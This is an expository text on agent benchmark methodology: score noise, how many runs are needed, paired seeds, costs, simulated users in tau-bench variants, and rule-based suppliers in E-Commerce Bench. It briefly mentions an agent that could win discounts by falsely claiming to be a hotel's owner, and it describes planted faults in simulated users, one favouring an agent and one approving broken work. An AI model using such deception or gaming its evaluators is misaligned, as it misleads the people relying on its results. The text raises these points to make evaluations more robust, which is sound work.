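The computer that hosts the environment also affects scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The strictest of the six settings tested stopped any container that exceeded this amount, and the loosest set no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

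Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models write the calculation themselves, without the packages.

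If one laboratory uses tight limits and another uses none, more runs will make each average more precise but will not remove the 6-point difference between them. Anthropic recommends that designers specify both the guaranteed resources and the higher level at which the system stops a container, and choose the two so that scores at either level are about the same. For Terminal-Bench, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount achieved this. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until they know the set-ups matched.

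Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are scored. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that such problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. An agent that passed 334 of those 477 tasks would score 70.0%. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it passed.

### Calculating the number of runs

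Suppose a designer wants to know whether agent A is better than agent B, and each agent gets n full evaluations. If a single evaluation has standard deviation s, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A conventional test at the 5% level reports a difference if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect a true difference d at least 80% of the time, d has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So d must equal (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n), which gives

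**n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²**

With s = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference requires 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, rounded up to 9 full evaluations per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

Scores on other benchmarks can vary much more. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to improve simple starting agents for five benchmarks. It also rescored the unmodified starting agent each time, which shows how much the score varies when the agent stays the same. The table applies the formula to the paper's standard deviations.

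| Benchmark | Tasks used | Standard deviation | Evaluations per agent to detect 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.5 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| τ³ (customer service) | 40 | 4.5 | 80 | 13 | 4 |
| OSWorld | 25 | 7.8 | 239 | 39 | 10 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 100 | 10.4 | 424 | 68 | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | 40 | 14.5 | 825 | 132 | 33 |
| PinchBench (office work) | 40 | 20.8 | 1,696 | 272 | 68 |

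Small numbers of tasks explain only part of this. Because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25/40), or 7.9 points, with 40 independent tasks, or 5 points with 100. Three of the five benchmarks are far above their limits. On the same 40 Terminal-Bench tasks, the same starting agent scored anywhere from 2.5% to 35%. Something probably affected many tasks at once, as a slow or failing service would. Adding tasks to an evaluation doesn't average out a disturbance that lasts for the whole evaluation, so a designer should spread evaluations over several days. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their pass rates changed with the time of day, but they haven't measured the effect.

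The standard deviations in the table are rough estimates, because Wang and colleagues had only four or five scores for each benchmark. With five scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The number of evaluations needed for a 5-point difference on OSWorld, estimated at 39, could therefore be as low as 14 or more than 300.

A designer can better estimate how much scores vary between runs by pooling several agents. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents three times each on two sets of tasks, which gave them eight baselines. They used the spread of each baseline to judge modified versions that they ran only once, assuming that these were no noisier than the baseline. They checked this assumption in nine cases and found no sign of extra noise in eight. With only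 three scores, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling all eight baselines would narrow this range to between about 0.7 and 1.5 times, if their spreads were similar.

The formula also works for repeated runs of a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran three agents on each of two models, 52 times per combination. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scores from runs that obeyed the task's rules had a median standard deviation of 0.0107 within a combination, while the averages of the six combinations differed by at most 0.0095. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents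 apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs each, depending on the model.

However, keeping the best permitted result of three runs improved the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst combinations. Someone who needs one good program can choose the best of a few attempts, but those attempts are too few to show which agent to buy.

### Using the same luck for both agents

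When an environment contains chance, testing both agents on the same seeds can reduce the number of runs. This is called pairing. Each seed gives one score for A and one for B, and the designer averages the differences. If the two scores have standard deviations s_A and s_B and correlation ρ, the variance of one difference is

**s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B**

Suppose both standard deviations are 10 points. With separate seeds, the correlation is 0 and the variance is 100 + 100 = 200. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 200 − 120 = 80. Sharing seeds therefore reduces the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point difference from 63 per agent to 26.

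The correlation depends on how much of the variation comes from the environment. Here, 60 of the 100 units of variance come from the seed, because some seeds have cheaper rooms and more generous clerks than others. This part affects both agents equally and cancels out of the difference. The other 40 units come from each agent's own randomness and don't cancel, so the variance of the difference is 40 + 40 = 80. SWE-bench has no such seeds. Both agents already face the same tasks, and the 1.5-point spread comes from repeating those tasks, so there is no shared variation left to remove.

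Designers can compare two agents under the same conditions as well as with the same seeds. Wang and colleagues rescored the starting agent each time they compared it with a modified version, instead of reusing one old baseline. If a service is slow that day, both scores should drop, although the score of the agent that uses the service more may drop further.

### Keeping random draws in step

Two agents run with the same seed can still get different answers to the same request. Suppose the seed's first two draws are 0.20 and 0.70, and a hotel clerk grants a discount if the next draw is at most 1/3. Agent A writes to the Cedar hotel first, uses 0.20 and gets the discount. Agent B first asks the Birch hotel to waive its cancellation fee, which uses up 0.20. When B then asks Cedar for the same discount, the draw is 0.70 and the clerk refuses.

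Both agents made the same request to the same clerk with the same seed, but one agent asked an extra question, which shifted every later random draw. After that, the two runs had little randomness in common, so pairing them lost much of its benefit.

*NetForge RL*, the network defence simulator, uses one random stream per episode for all actions that involve chance. This is enough to replay an episode exactly, but two different defenders would probably stop getting matching random numbers as soon as one of them triggered an extra draw.

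The remedy is to compute each draw from the event it decides:

**draw = h(seed, event)**

Here h is a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any text into a number that looks random. The event could be "Cedar, first discount request, 12 March". With a given seed, this event always produces the same draw, no matter what the agent did beforehand. A second request has its own label and therefore its own draw, so an agent can't change the clerk's answer by inserting a question elsewhere.

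The designer has to choose the labels carefully. If a label includes the time or exact wording of a request, two agents will rarely share it. If it is too broad, such as "discount request", every hotel will give the same answer. Some events also occur in only one of the two runs. If agent A never contacts Cedar, for example, the random outcome B gets there has no counterpart in A's run. The correlation therefore usually falls as runs grow longer and the agents' choices diverge, so a designer should measure it in a pilot before relying on a smaller number of runs.

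### What a full evaluation costs

Long benchmarks are expensive to repeat. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which agents extend a codebase through a series of dependent tasks, puts the cost of one full evaluation with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $500. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for 15 models on 196 similar steps, in which agents extend their own earlier code. The last column below shows what it would cost to evaluate two equally expensive agents nine times each.

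| Benchmark | Model | One evaluation | Nine evaluations of each of two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | GPT 5.3 Spark | $37 | $669 |
| SlopCodeBench | GPT 5.5 | $296 | $5,321 |
| SWE-Milestone | Claude Opus 4.5 | about $500 | about $9,000 |
| SlopCodeBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | $621 | $11,174 |

Nine evaluations would probably not be enough to detect a 2-point difference on either benchmark, because that number is based on the small spread of a 500-task benchmark. Time is a constraint too. The slowest model on SlopCodeBench took 31 minutes per step on average, and some problems have eight steps that must run in order, so each of those problems would take that model about four hours, however many computers are available.

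Cost can rise much faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the harness sends the model the whole history every time. A 20-step run then uses 210,000 input tokens, while a 200-step run uses 20.1 million, or 96 times as many. At $1 per million tokens, the first costs 21 cents and the second about $20. The leading models already averaged between 175 and 269 steps per task in *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work across several applications. A simulated year of running a business might take 2,000 steps, which would use about 2 billion tokens and cost $2,000. In practice the harness would have to shorten the history, which would reduce the cost but could leave the agent without information from earlier steps.

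Model providers usually charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored, and this discount can affect the cost of a run more than the choice of agent does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with an agent called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, at list prices. The service had reused about 98% of pi's input but at most 11% of Claude Code's. At pi's rate of reuse, a Claude Code run would have cost about $0.20. On another model, Claude Code's input was reused normally, so a designer should check the actual bill for each combination of agent and model before planning hundreds of runs.

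### What a fixed budget buys

A designer with $1,000 to spend on each of two agents could buy 2,000 short runs per agent at $0.50 each, or 20 long runs at $50 each. If both agents succeed about half the time, the short runs give the designer the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 percentage points. With the long runs, the difference would have to be about 44 points, such as 30% against 74%, for the same chance of detection.

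For the short runs, the designer must also choose between more tasks and more repetitions. More tasks are better if the aim is to predict performance on other tasks of the same kind. For the SWE-bench combination that averaged 34.4%, about half of the variance in individual results came from luck within a task and half from differences between tasks. If 500 runs are spread over 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its estimated wider success rate is 2.1 points. With ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, it is 5.0 points, because repeating tasks gives no information about how the agent would do on tasks outside the set. A few repetitions are still necessary to estimate pass^k or to measure how much the agent's results vary on the same task.

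Long runs can yield more than one result each, which makes them less wasteful than the comparison suggests. But results from the same run aren't independent, since an early mistake can affect every later result. SWE-Milestone has 98 tasks in 7 sequences, an average of 14 each. If results within a sequence had a correlation of 0.3, the 98 tasks would carry as much information as 98 / (1 + 13 × 0.3) = 20 independent ones.

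Partial credit helps distinguish models when full success is rare. The best models on SaaS-Bench completed four of its 106 tasks (3.8%), and several others completed two. That difference is too small to rank models on. Partial-credit scores ranged more widely, from about 30% to 44% among the leading models.

A small test can still be worth running often. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) use 32 runs per agent, few enough to check their coding assistant for new faults every night. They report little variation between evaluations, which is plausible because their overall score averages six measures, most of them graded in steps, and such a score can vary less than a count of passes. If each run were instead marked pass or fail and about half passed, a nightly test of 32 runs would reliably detect only drops of about 35 percentage points or more.

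It makes sense for many designers to split the budget between short and long runs. Short runs are the only affordable way to rank agents that perform similarly. A few long runs on shared seeds are enough to look for large effects that short tasks can't produce, such as an agent handling every booking correctly but spending the year's travel budget by June.

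## Choosing who answers the agent

In the fixed hotel task, a script answers every message with the same acknowledgement. A designer who wants the other party to adapt can replace the script with a rule-based program, a language model or a person. The choice determines what the agent can find out by asking, whether another laboratory can repeat the conversation, and what each run costs.

### Four replies to a changed date

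Suppose the responder plays the traveller, who has to give a talk on the morning of 13 March but hasn't told the agent. Alder has just sold its last room for the nights of 12 and 13 March. The agent asks whether to book a room there for the nights of 13 and 14 March instead. The traveller should refuse, because they would arrive after the talk.

| Responder | Possible reply | How it could go wrong |
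|---|---|---|
| Script | "Thank you, please go ahead." | The author wrote the reply without knowing what the agent would ask |
| Rule-based program | "No, I must arrive by the 12th." | The program doesn't recognise "a day later" as a date |
| Language model | "I speak on the 13th, so that's too late. Does Cedar have a room?" | The model agrees to the new dates to be polite |
| Person | "No good. What about the 11th?" | The person has forgotten about the talk |

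A script sends its author's messages in a set order, so it is perfectly repeatable and costs almost nothing, but it can't react to anything. BFCL v3, a test of how well models call software functions, uses a scripted user, who reveals a fixed series of requests one by one. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, object that such a user can't answer questions. In the hotel task, the agent rightly asks a question, but the script's next message looks like consent, so the agent books the wrong nights and fails. A script works better for a party that only delivers information, such as a system that sends booking confirmations.

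A rule-based program works out its reply from the agent's message and some stored facts. Here it could look for a date in the message and compare it with a list of acceptable first nights, 11 and 12 March. The same message always gets the same reply, and a seed can control any randomness. Each run takes little compute, but the author has to foresee what agents will propose, and no rule here covers an agent that suggests one night at Birch and the next at Alder.

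A language model can respond to any proposal, however the agent phrases it. Its replies vary between runs, and they can change permanently when its maker withdraws the model. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their experiments in *Lost in Simulation*, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

A person can also do unplanned things, such as asking the conference to move the talk. No two conversations will be the same, but the average results can still match. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had three separate groups of people play the customer in the same 165 tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity in behaviour, ratings and results, the groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best of 31 language models scored 76.0 when compared with the people. Human responders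 can therefore give a reproducible distribution of scores if the second laboratory recruits similar people.

People are much more expensive than language models. Seshadri and colleagues' participants took about 35 to 40 minutes to do four tasks, which comes to about $2.30 per conversation at an assumed wage of $15 an hour. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paid between $0.006 and $0.18 per conversation for seven language models in the same role. Evaluating two agents nine times each on 165 tasks takes 2,970 conversations, which would cost about $7,000 in wages or $52 with a model at 1.75 cents per conversation. Neither figure includes the cost of running the agents.

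### How tau-bench simulates a customer

Earlier tests of dialogue systems used recorded conversations, rule-based users or people recruited online. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues had a language model play the customer instead. The benchmark, usually spelled tau-bench, has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. A run has four stages:

1. The software loads a database of customers and orders or flights. The agent receives tools for reading and changing it, and a policy document that sets out, for example, which orders a customer may exchange.
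2. The customer model receives a private instruction with a name, a request and some preferences, and it opens the conversation.
3. At each step the agent either uses a tool or writes to the customer. The database follows fixed rules, while the model generates the customer's replies afresh in every run. The customer can't see what the agent does with its tools.
4. The customer model ends the conversation with a stop signal. The grader passes the run if the database matches the one correct final state and the agent's messages contain any information that the customer had to receive.

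In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages must include 54.04 and 41.64.

The instruction has to be this precise so that the correct outcome stays the same even though the customer improvises the conversation. If the instruction didn't specify a payment method, the model playing the customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the grader would fail one of those runs. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each instruction with an agent and revised it until they found no more ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked those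 that the agent rarely or never passed.

This makes grading simple, but it excludes much of what customers do. A traveller who would be equally happy with Alder a day earlier or Cedar at €165 can't appear in such a benchmark, because two different reservations would be correct.

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, to measure how reliably an agent copes with these variations. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is

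**pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120 = 47%. Simply cubing the observed 80% gives 51%, which is too high on average. GPT-4o passed about 61% of shop attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### A customer who can also act

The customer in tau-bench can only talk, but *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. In the hotel task, the equivalent would be requiring the traveller to approve the payment on a phone that the agent can't control.

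Suppose a customer has no mobile data because the phone is in airplane mode. The software puts the simulated phone in airplane mode, and the customer model reports the problem. The agent looks up the customer's account and asks what the status bar shows. The customer model calls a tool to read the phone, then describes the result to the agent. When the agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, the customer model calls another tool, which changes the phone's state. The grader then checks whether the phone is connected.

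The agent's actions also affect the phone. For example, if the agent enables roaming on the account, the phone can connect abroad. Both parties act on one shared state, but each can see and change only part of it. The customer has 30 tools and the agent has 13. The designers kept the customer's tools simple so that the customer could carry out requests but would still need help with the diagnosis.

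Every fault comes with functions that create it, fix it and check that it is gone. Combining faults from 15 groups produced 2,285 tasks. The software confirmed that each task was solvable and didn't count as solved until the last fix was applied. The benchmark uses 114 of these tasks.

Agents did much worse when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower and o4-mini 25 points lower. Agents did better with a customer described as a fairly confident 41-year-old office administrator than with one described as an anxious 64-year-old retired librarian. With no description, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

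### How often simulated users break their instructions

To check their simulated customers, Barres, Dong and colleagues had two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the instruction.

| Domain | Conversations | With any error | With a critical error |
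|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

They attribute the lower rate in telecom to the customer's tools. A model that can read a phone's state has less to make up than one with only a written description. The difference in total errors is large, but the difference in critical errors could be due to chance. Telecom had only three critical errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

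Critical errors limit the score that any agent can reach. If they make 12% of conversations impossible to pass, an agent that would otherwise pass 95% of tasks scores 0.95 × 0.88 = 84%. This limit mattered little when GPT-4.1 passed 34% of telecom tasks, but it matters more now that GPT-5.5 has passed up to 96.5% of them in Jain and Sandhu's experiments.

Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the user model across 375 tasks from the tau-bench family. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task based on the user's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria, and Claude then applied them to the conversations.

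| User model | Cost per conversation | Runs in which the user met every criterion | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.006 | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.014 | 59.9% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-26B | $0.015 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| Gemma-31B | $0.018 | 84.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 61.2% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 86.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 77.8% | 78.4% |

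The same agent's score varied by 15.2 points depending on which model simulated the user, more than the gap between many competing agents. The most expensive simulated user was not the one that followed its instructions most reliably. A high agent score also doesn't show that the simulated user behaved correctly, since the agent did well with Qwen, which broke its instructions in almost two out of five runs.

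Users broke their instructions in 24.4% of the agent's successful runs. The most common breach was giving information before the agent asked for it. One telecom customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. The pass rate was only 4 points lower on average when users did this. But in successful runs, the early information saved the agent about one tool call, so it received full marks for an easier task. Users rarely abandoned their goal, but when they did, the pass rate fell by 52 points.

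These results seem to contradict the earlier audit on telecom. The annotators found the fewest errors there, but the seven users that Jain and Sandhu tested met every criterion in an average of only 55% of telecom runs, compared with 82% in retail. The two studies used different user models, and a single early disclosure was enough to fail a run in the later one, which human annotators may have treated more leniently. The automatic judge also missed some faults. The software's records showed that the customer had not taken a required action in 54 telecom runs, yet the judge passed 23 of them on every criterion.

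The choice of user model also affects scores on other benchmarks. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work with people, GPT-4.1 passed between 26.7% and 40.0% of 60 tasks, depending on which of four models played the user. The agent did better with any of these users than it did alone, so the main conclusion didn't depend on the choice. A designer can have more confidence in a large difference that appears with several user models than in the score from any one of them.

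### Simulated users beside real people

A user model can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the simulated customer in tau-bench with 451 people, while keeping the tasks, the agent (GPT-5.2) and the grader the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose user models, at rates of up to 77.8%.

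The models were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, while people used them in 15%. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Models also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates all at once, and they complained less when something went wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

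A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic either. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role, and one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulated user could therefore match the human success rate by being too helpful in some conversations and confused in others.

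Seshadri and colleagues examined how the gap varies with task difficulty. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

With American participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations, fairly close to the 50% it averaged with the simulated customer on the tasks chosen. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Across the six levels of success with the simulated customer, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 points.

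Part of this gap probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The agent therefore probably failed some of the tasks in the 0% group by chance, and would have done better on them in a second test even with the same simulated customer. Rerunning the 18 tasks with the simulated customer would show how much of the gap is due to people.

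The study also found large differences in success rates between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A single simulated customer can't represent both groups, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

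Human participants also made mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated customer, and found that the customer alone was responsible for 62% of the first group and 40% of the second. The participants were playing a role from a written sheet. Real customers also forget things and misread questions, but someone who has bought an office chair is less likely to forget that they want to exchange it. The agent may therefore score somewhat higher with real customers than it did with these participants.

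Attempts to make simulated users more realistic have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some groups by telling the model to be less polite. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a description based on their findings, some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Training a user model may work better than instructing one. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes user models that were trained on real conversations and exposed assistants' weaknesses that had not shown up with more cooperative users. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduced a user model trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when both were tested with nine user models new to them. Those nine were also simulated, so the result doesn't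 show that the agents would do better with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. The set should cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks. The designer should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same with people.

### Why some studies find few errors

Two papers report much better simulated users. In AppWorld-UL, where agents carry out everyday tasks in nine simulated applications, Chen and colleagues judged only 4 of 312 user replies (1.3%) to be wrong. In *VitaBench* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, two annotators rated how well the simulated user kept to the information it was given in 100 conversations, and the average score was 9.48 out of 10.

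One reason is that the AppWorld-UL user has much less to do. Chen and colleagues took complete tasks and removed a piece of information from each. For example, an agent might have to attach a workout note to an email and find two such notes. The user model receives the missing information as a question with a set answer. When the agent asks something, the user model checks whether the question matches one on its list. If it does, the model gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise, it tells the agent to decide for itself.

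The studies also count different things.

| Source | Standard of comparison | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres, Dong and colleagues | User's instructions | Conversation | 16–47% with an error |
| Jain and Sandhu | User's instructions | Successful run | 24.4% with a breach |
| Chen and colleagues | Set answers | Single reply | 1.3% wrong |
| *VitaBench* | Instructions and profile | Average rating | 9.48 out of 10 |
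| Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Real people | Agent's success rate | Up to 14 points too high |

The same errors give a much lower rate per reply than per conversation. If each reply has a 1.3% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, a conversation with ten replies has a 12% chance of containing at least one error. This is close to the rate of critical errors in the retail audit. Most AppWorld-UL tasks need only one to three answers, so few runs are affected.

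An average rating can also hide a few serious failures. If 95 conversations score 10 and five score 0, the average is still 9.5. The VitaBench team examined 76 unmet grading criteria in runs by Claude Opus 4.1 and attributed 9.2% of them to the simulated user.

How much an error matters also depends on the task. Early disclosure had little effect on scores in the tau-bench family. It would change scores greatly in AppWorld-UL, where the main difficulty is noticing that something is missing. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it got all the answers at the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything.

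Checks designed to assess simulated users can miss important faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a tendency to stop early. Three existing sets of checks each detected five or six. None detected a user that favoured one agent, although this fault changed the agents' ranking. Users told to approve broken work received higher combined scores than normal users. The team's new set of checks detected all ten faults, but it was developed in response to these gaps, so new faults would be a harder test.

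### Fixed rules with a language model's voice

All these users share a weakness in bargaining. A clerk played by a language model might give a discount because the agent claims to be the hotel's owner. The agent would then get a good price by exploiting the model, which is weak evidence of how it would do with a real clerk.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using fixed rules to decide every supplier price, concession and acceptance, and a language model only to turn those decisions into messages. Its agents start with ¥100,000 and run online shops for a simulated year, buying stock from 576 suppliers. In Vending-Bench, an earlier business simulation, language models made the suppliers' decisions as well as writing their messages.

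Each supplier has a hidden minimum price for each product. The agent writes a free-form message with its offer in a marked block. A program reads the offer and applies rules to accept it, make a counter-offer or end the negotiation. The faster the agent has been raising its price, the firmer the supplier's counter-offers are. Acceptances and walk-outs are partly random, but a seed fixes the random draws, so the same series of offers always gets the same decisions.

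The language model then writes the supplier's reply, which must state the exact price; the suggested tone comes from the rules. If the reply gives the wrong price, the software does not complete the deal at that price. A formula calculates daily sales from the price, the season, the shop's reputation and similar factors, so no language model is needed for customers.

One supplier opened at ¥149.81 for an item that the agent could resell for about ¥199.75, and its hidden minimum was ¥101.27. Fan and colleagues measure bargaining by the share of the range between resale price and minimum that the agent keeps:

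**share = (resale price − agreed price) / (resale price − minimum)**

An agent that accepts the opening price keeps 49.94/98.48 = 51%. One that bargains down to ¥120 keeps 81%.

Of the 576 suppliers, 152 are fraudulent. Some charge inflated prices and offer memberships or discounts that never materialise. Others agree to a normal price, then deliver only 60–70% of the goods or send defective stock. The agent can't tell from opening prices which suppliers are honest. It has to notice suspicious messages or unusually stubborn bargaining, or it finds out too late from a poor delivery.

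### What 18 models earned

Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. The table gives the averages for eight of them. The other ten finished with between ¥47,000 and ¥301,000.

| Model | Final assets | Share of bargaining range kept | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | 67.2% | 18.5% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | 77.2% | 3.5% | 0 of 5 |
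| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | 70.0% | 16.6% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | 66.2% | 5.4% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | 71.3% | 6.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥259,000 | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | 59.6% | 17.2% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,000 | 62.5% | 20.1% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but finished in the middle on assets. Agents could survive fraud because the inflated prices were within the range that honest suppliers might quote, and short deliveries still contained most of the goods. A company choosing a purchasing agent by its final assets could therefore pick one that sends almost a fifth of its spending to fraudulent suppliers.

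The lead of GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude Fable 5 is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fraud ranking is much less certain. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation of the fraud share across five runs was larger than its average, because a few large orders could determine the result.

Few models used what they had learned about a supplier. For repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, Fan and colleagues compared the actual order of the agreed prices with random reorderings. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash overpaid less, relative to the best price they had already obtained, in the actual order than in a random one. Fan and several co-authors work on Alibaba's Qwen models, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the comparison. The code is public, and the suppliers follow fixed rules, which makes this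 easier than with improvised suppliers.

### What the rules leave out

Suppose the clerk at Cedar follows rules that consider only the price. Another client has flexible dates, and the agent offers to move the stay to 15 and 16 March, when the hotel is half empty, in return for a €140 rate. A human clerk might well accept, because an empty room earns nothing. The rule-based clerk ignores the new dates and answers with €160. Using a language model to word the reply can make the refusal sound reasonable, but the rules still prevent the clerk from accepting the better deal.

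The designer could extend the rules to cover dates, then early payment, longer stays and repeat business. Each addition rewards one more kind of good proposal, but someone has to think of it first. An agent with an unusual talent for finding arrangements that suit both sides will look no better than one that only haggles over the price. To find the gaps, the designer can have people play the clerk in a pilot, collect the offers that the rules can't handle, and add the common ones to the rules before freezing the version.

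Rules can also make a risky strategy look safe. Fan and colleagues note that firm bargaining wins better prices but can end without a deal. In their results, only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, and the agent refused in 72 of those. A model trained to bargain in this environment could learn that suppliers never walk away.

The wording can't change a price directly, but it can still affect what the agent does next. Two messages that both state a price of ¥140 may differ in tone, and the agent might accept one and respond to the other with a new offer. From then on the rules receive different offers, and the two runs diverge. The effect should be strongest for fraud, where the messages contain much of the evidence. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this randomness affects the fraud scores.

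A designer could reduce the effect of varied wording by storing the message for each decision and reusing it whenever the same negotiation recurs, although new offers would still need new messages. To measure the effect, the designer could copy a negotiation just before the supplier replies and give the agent several differently worded versions of the same decision. If the agent's next offer varies more across versions than across repeated readings of one version, the wording is affecting the result.

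## Making the world change while the agent works

The simulated customers and suppliers described so far act only when the agent contacts them. On a real booking site, other guests take rooms and hotels change their terms while the agent is doing something else. A designer can add events like these and keep runs repeatable, as long as each event depends only on the agent's actions, a simulated clock and a random seed.

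### What starts an event

*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that adds outside events to existing tasks. Each event has one of three triggers and can happen only once per run.

An event can follow *a given action*. The designer chooses a tool call, such as opening Alder's page, and the software checks every completed call against it. If they match, the software then applies the event, so the agent receives an answer that is true at that moment but out of date by its next step.

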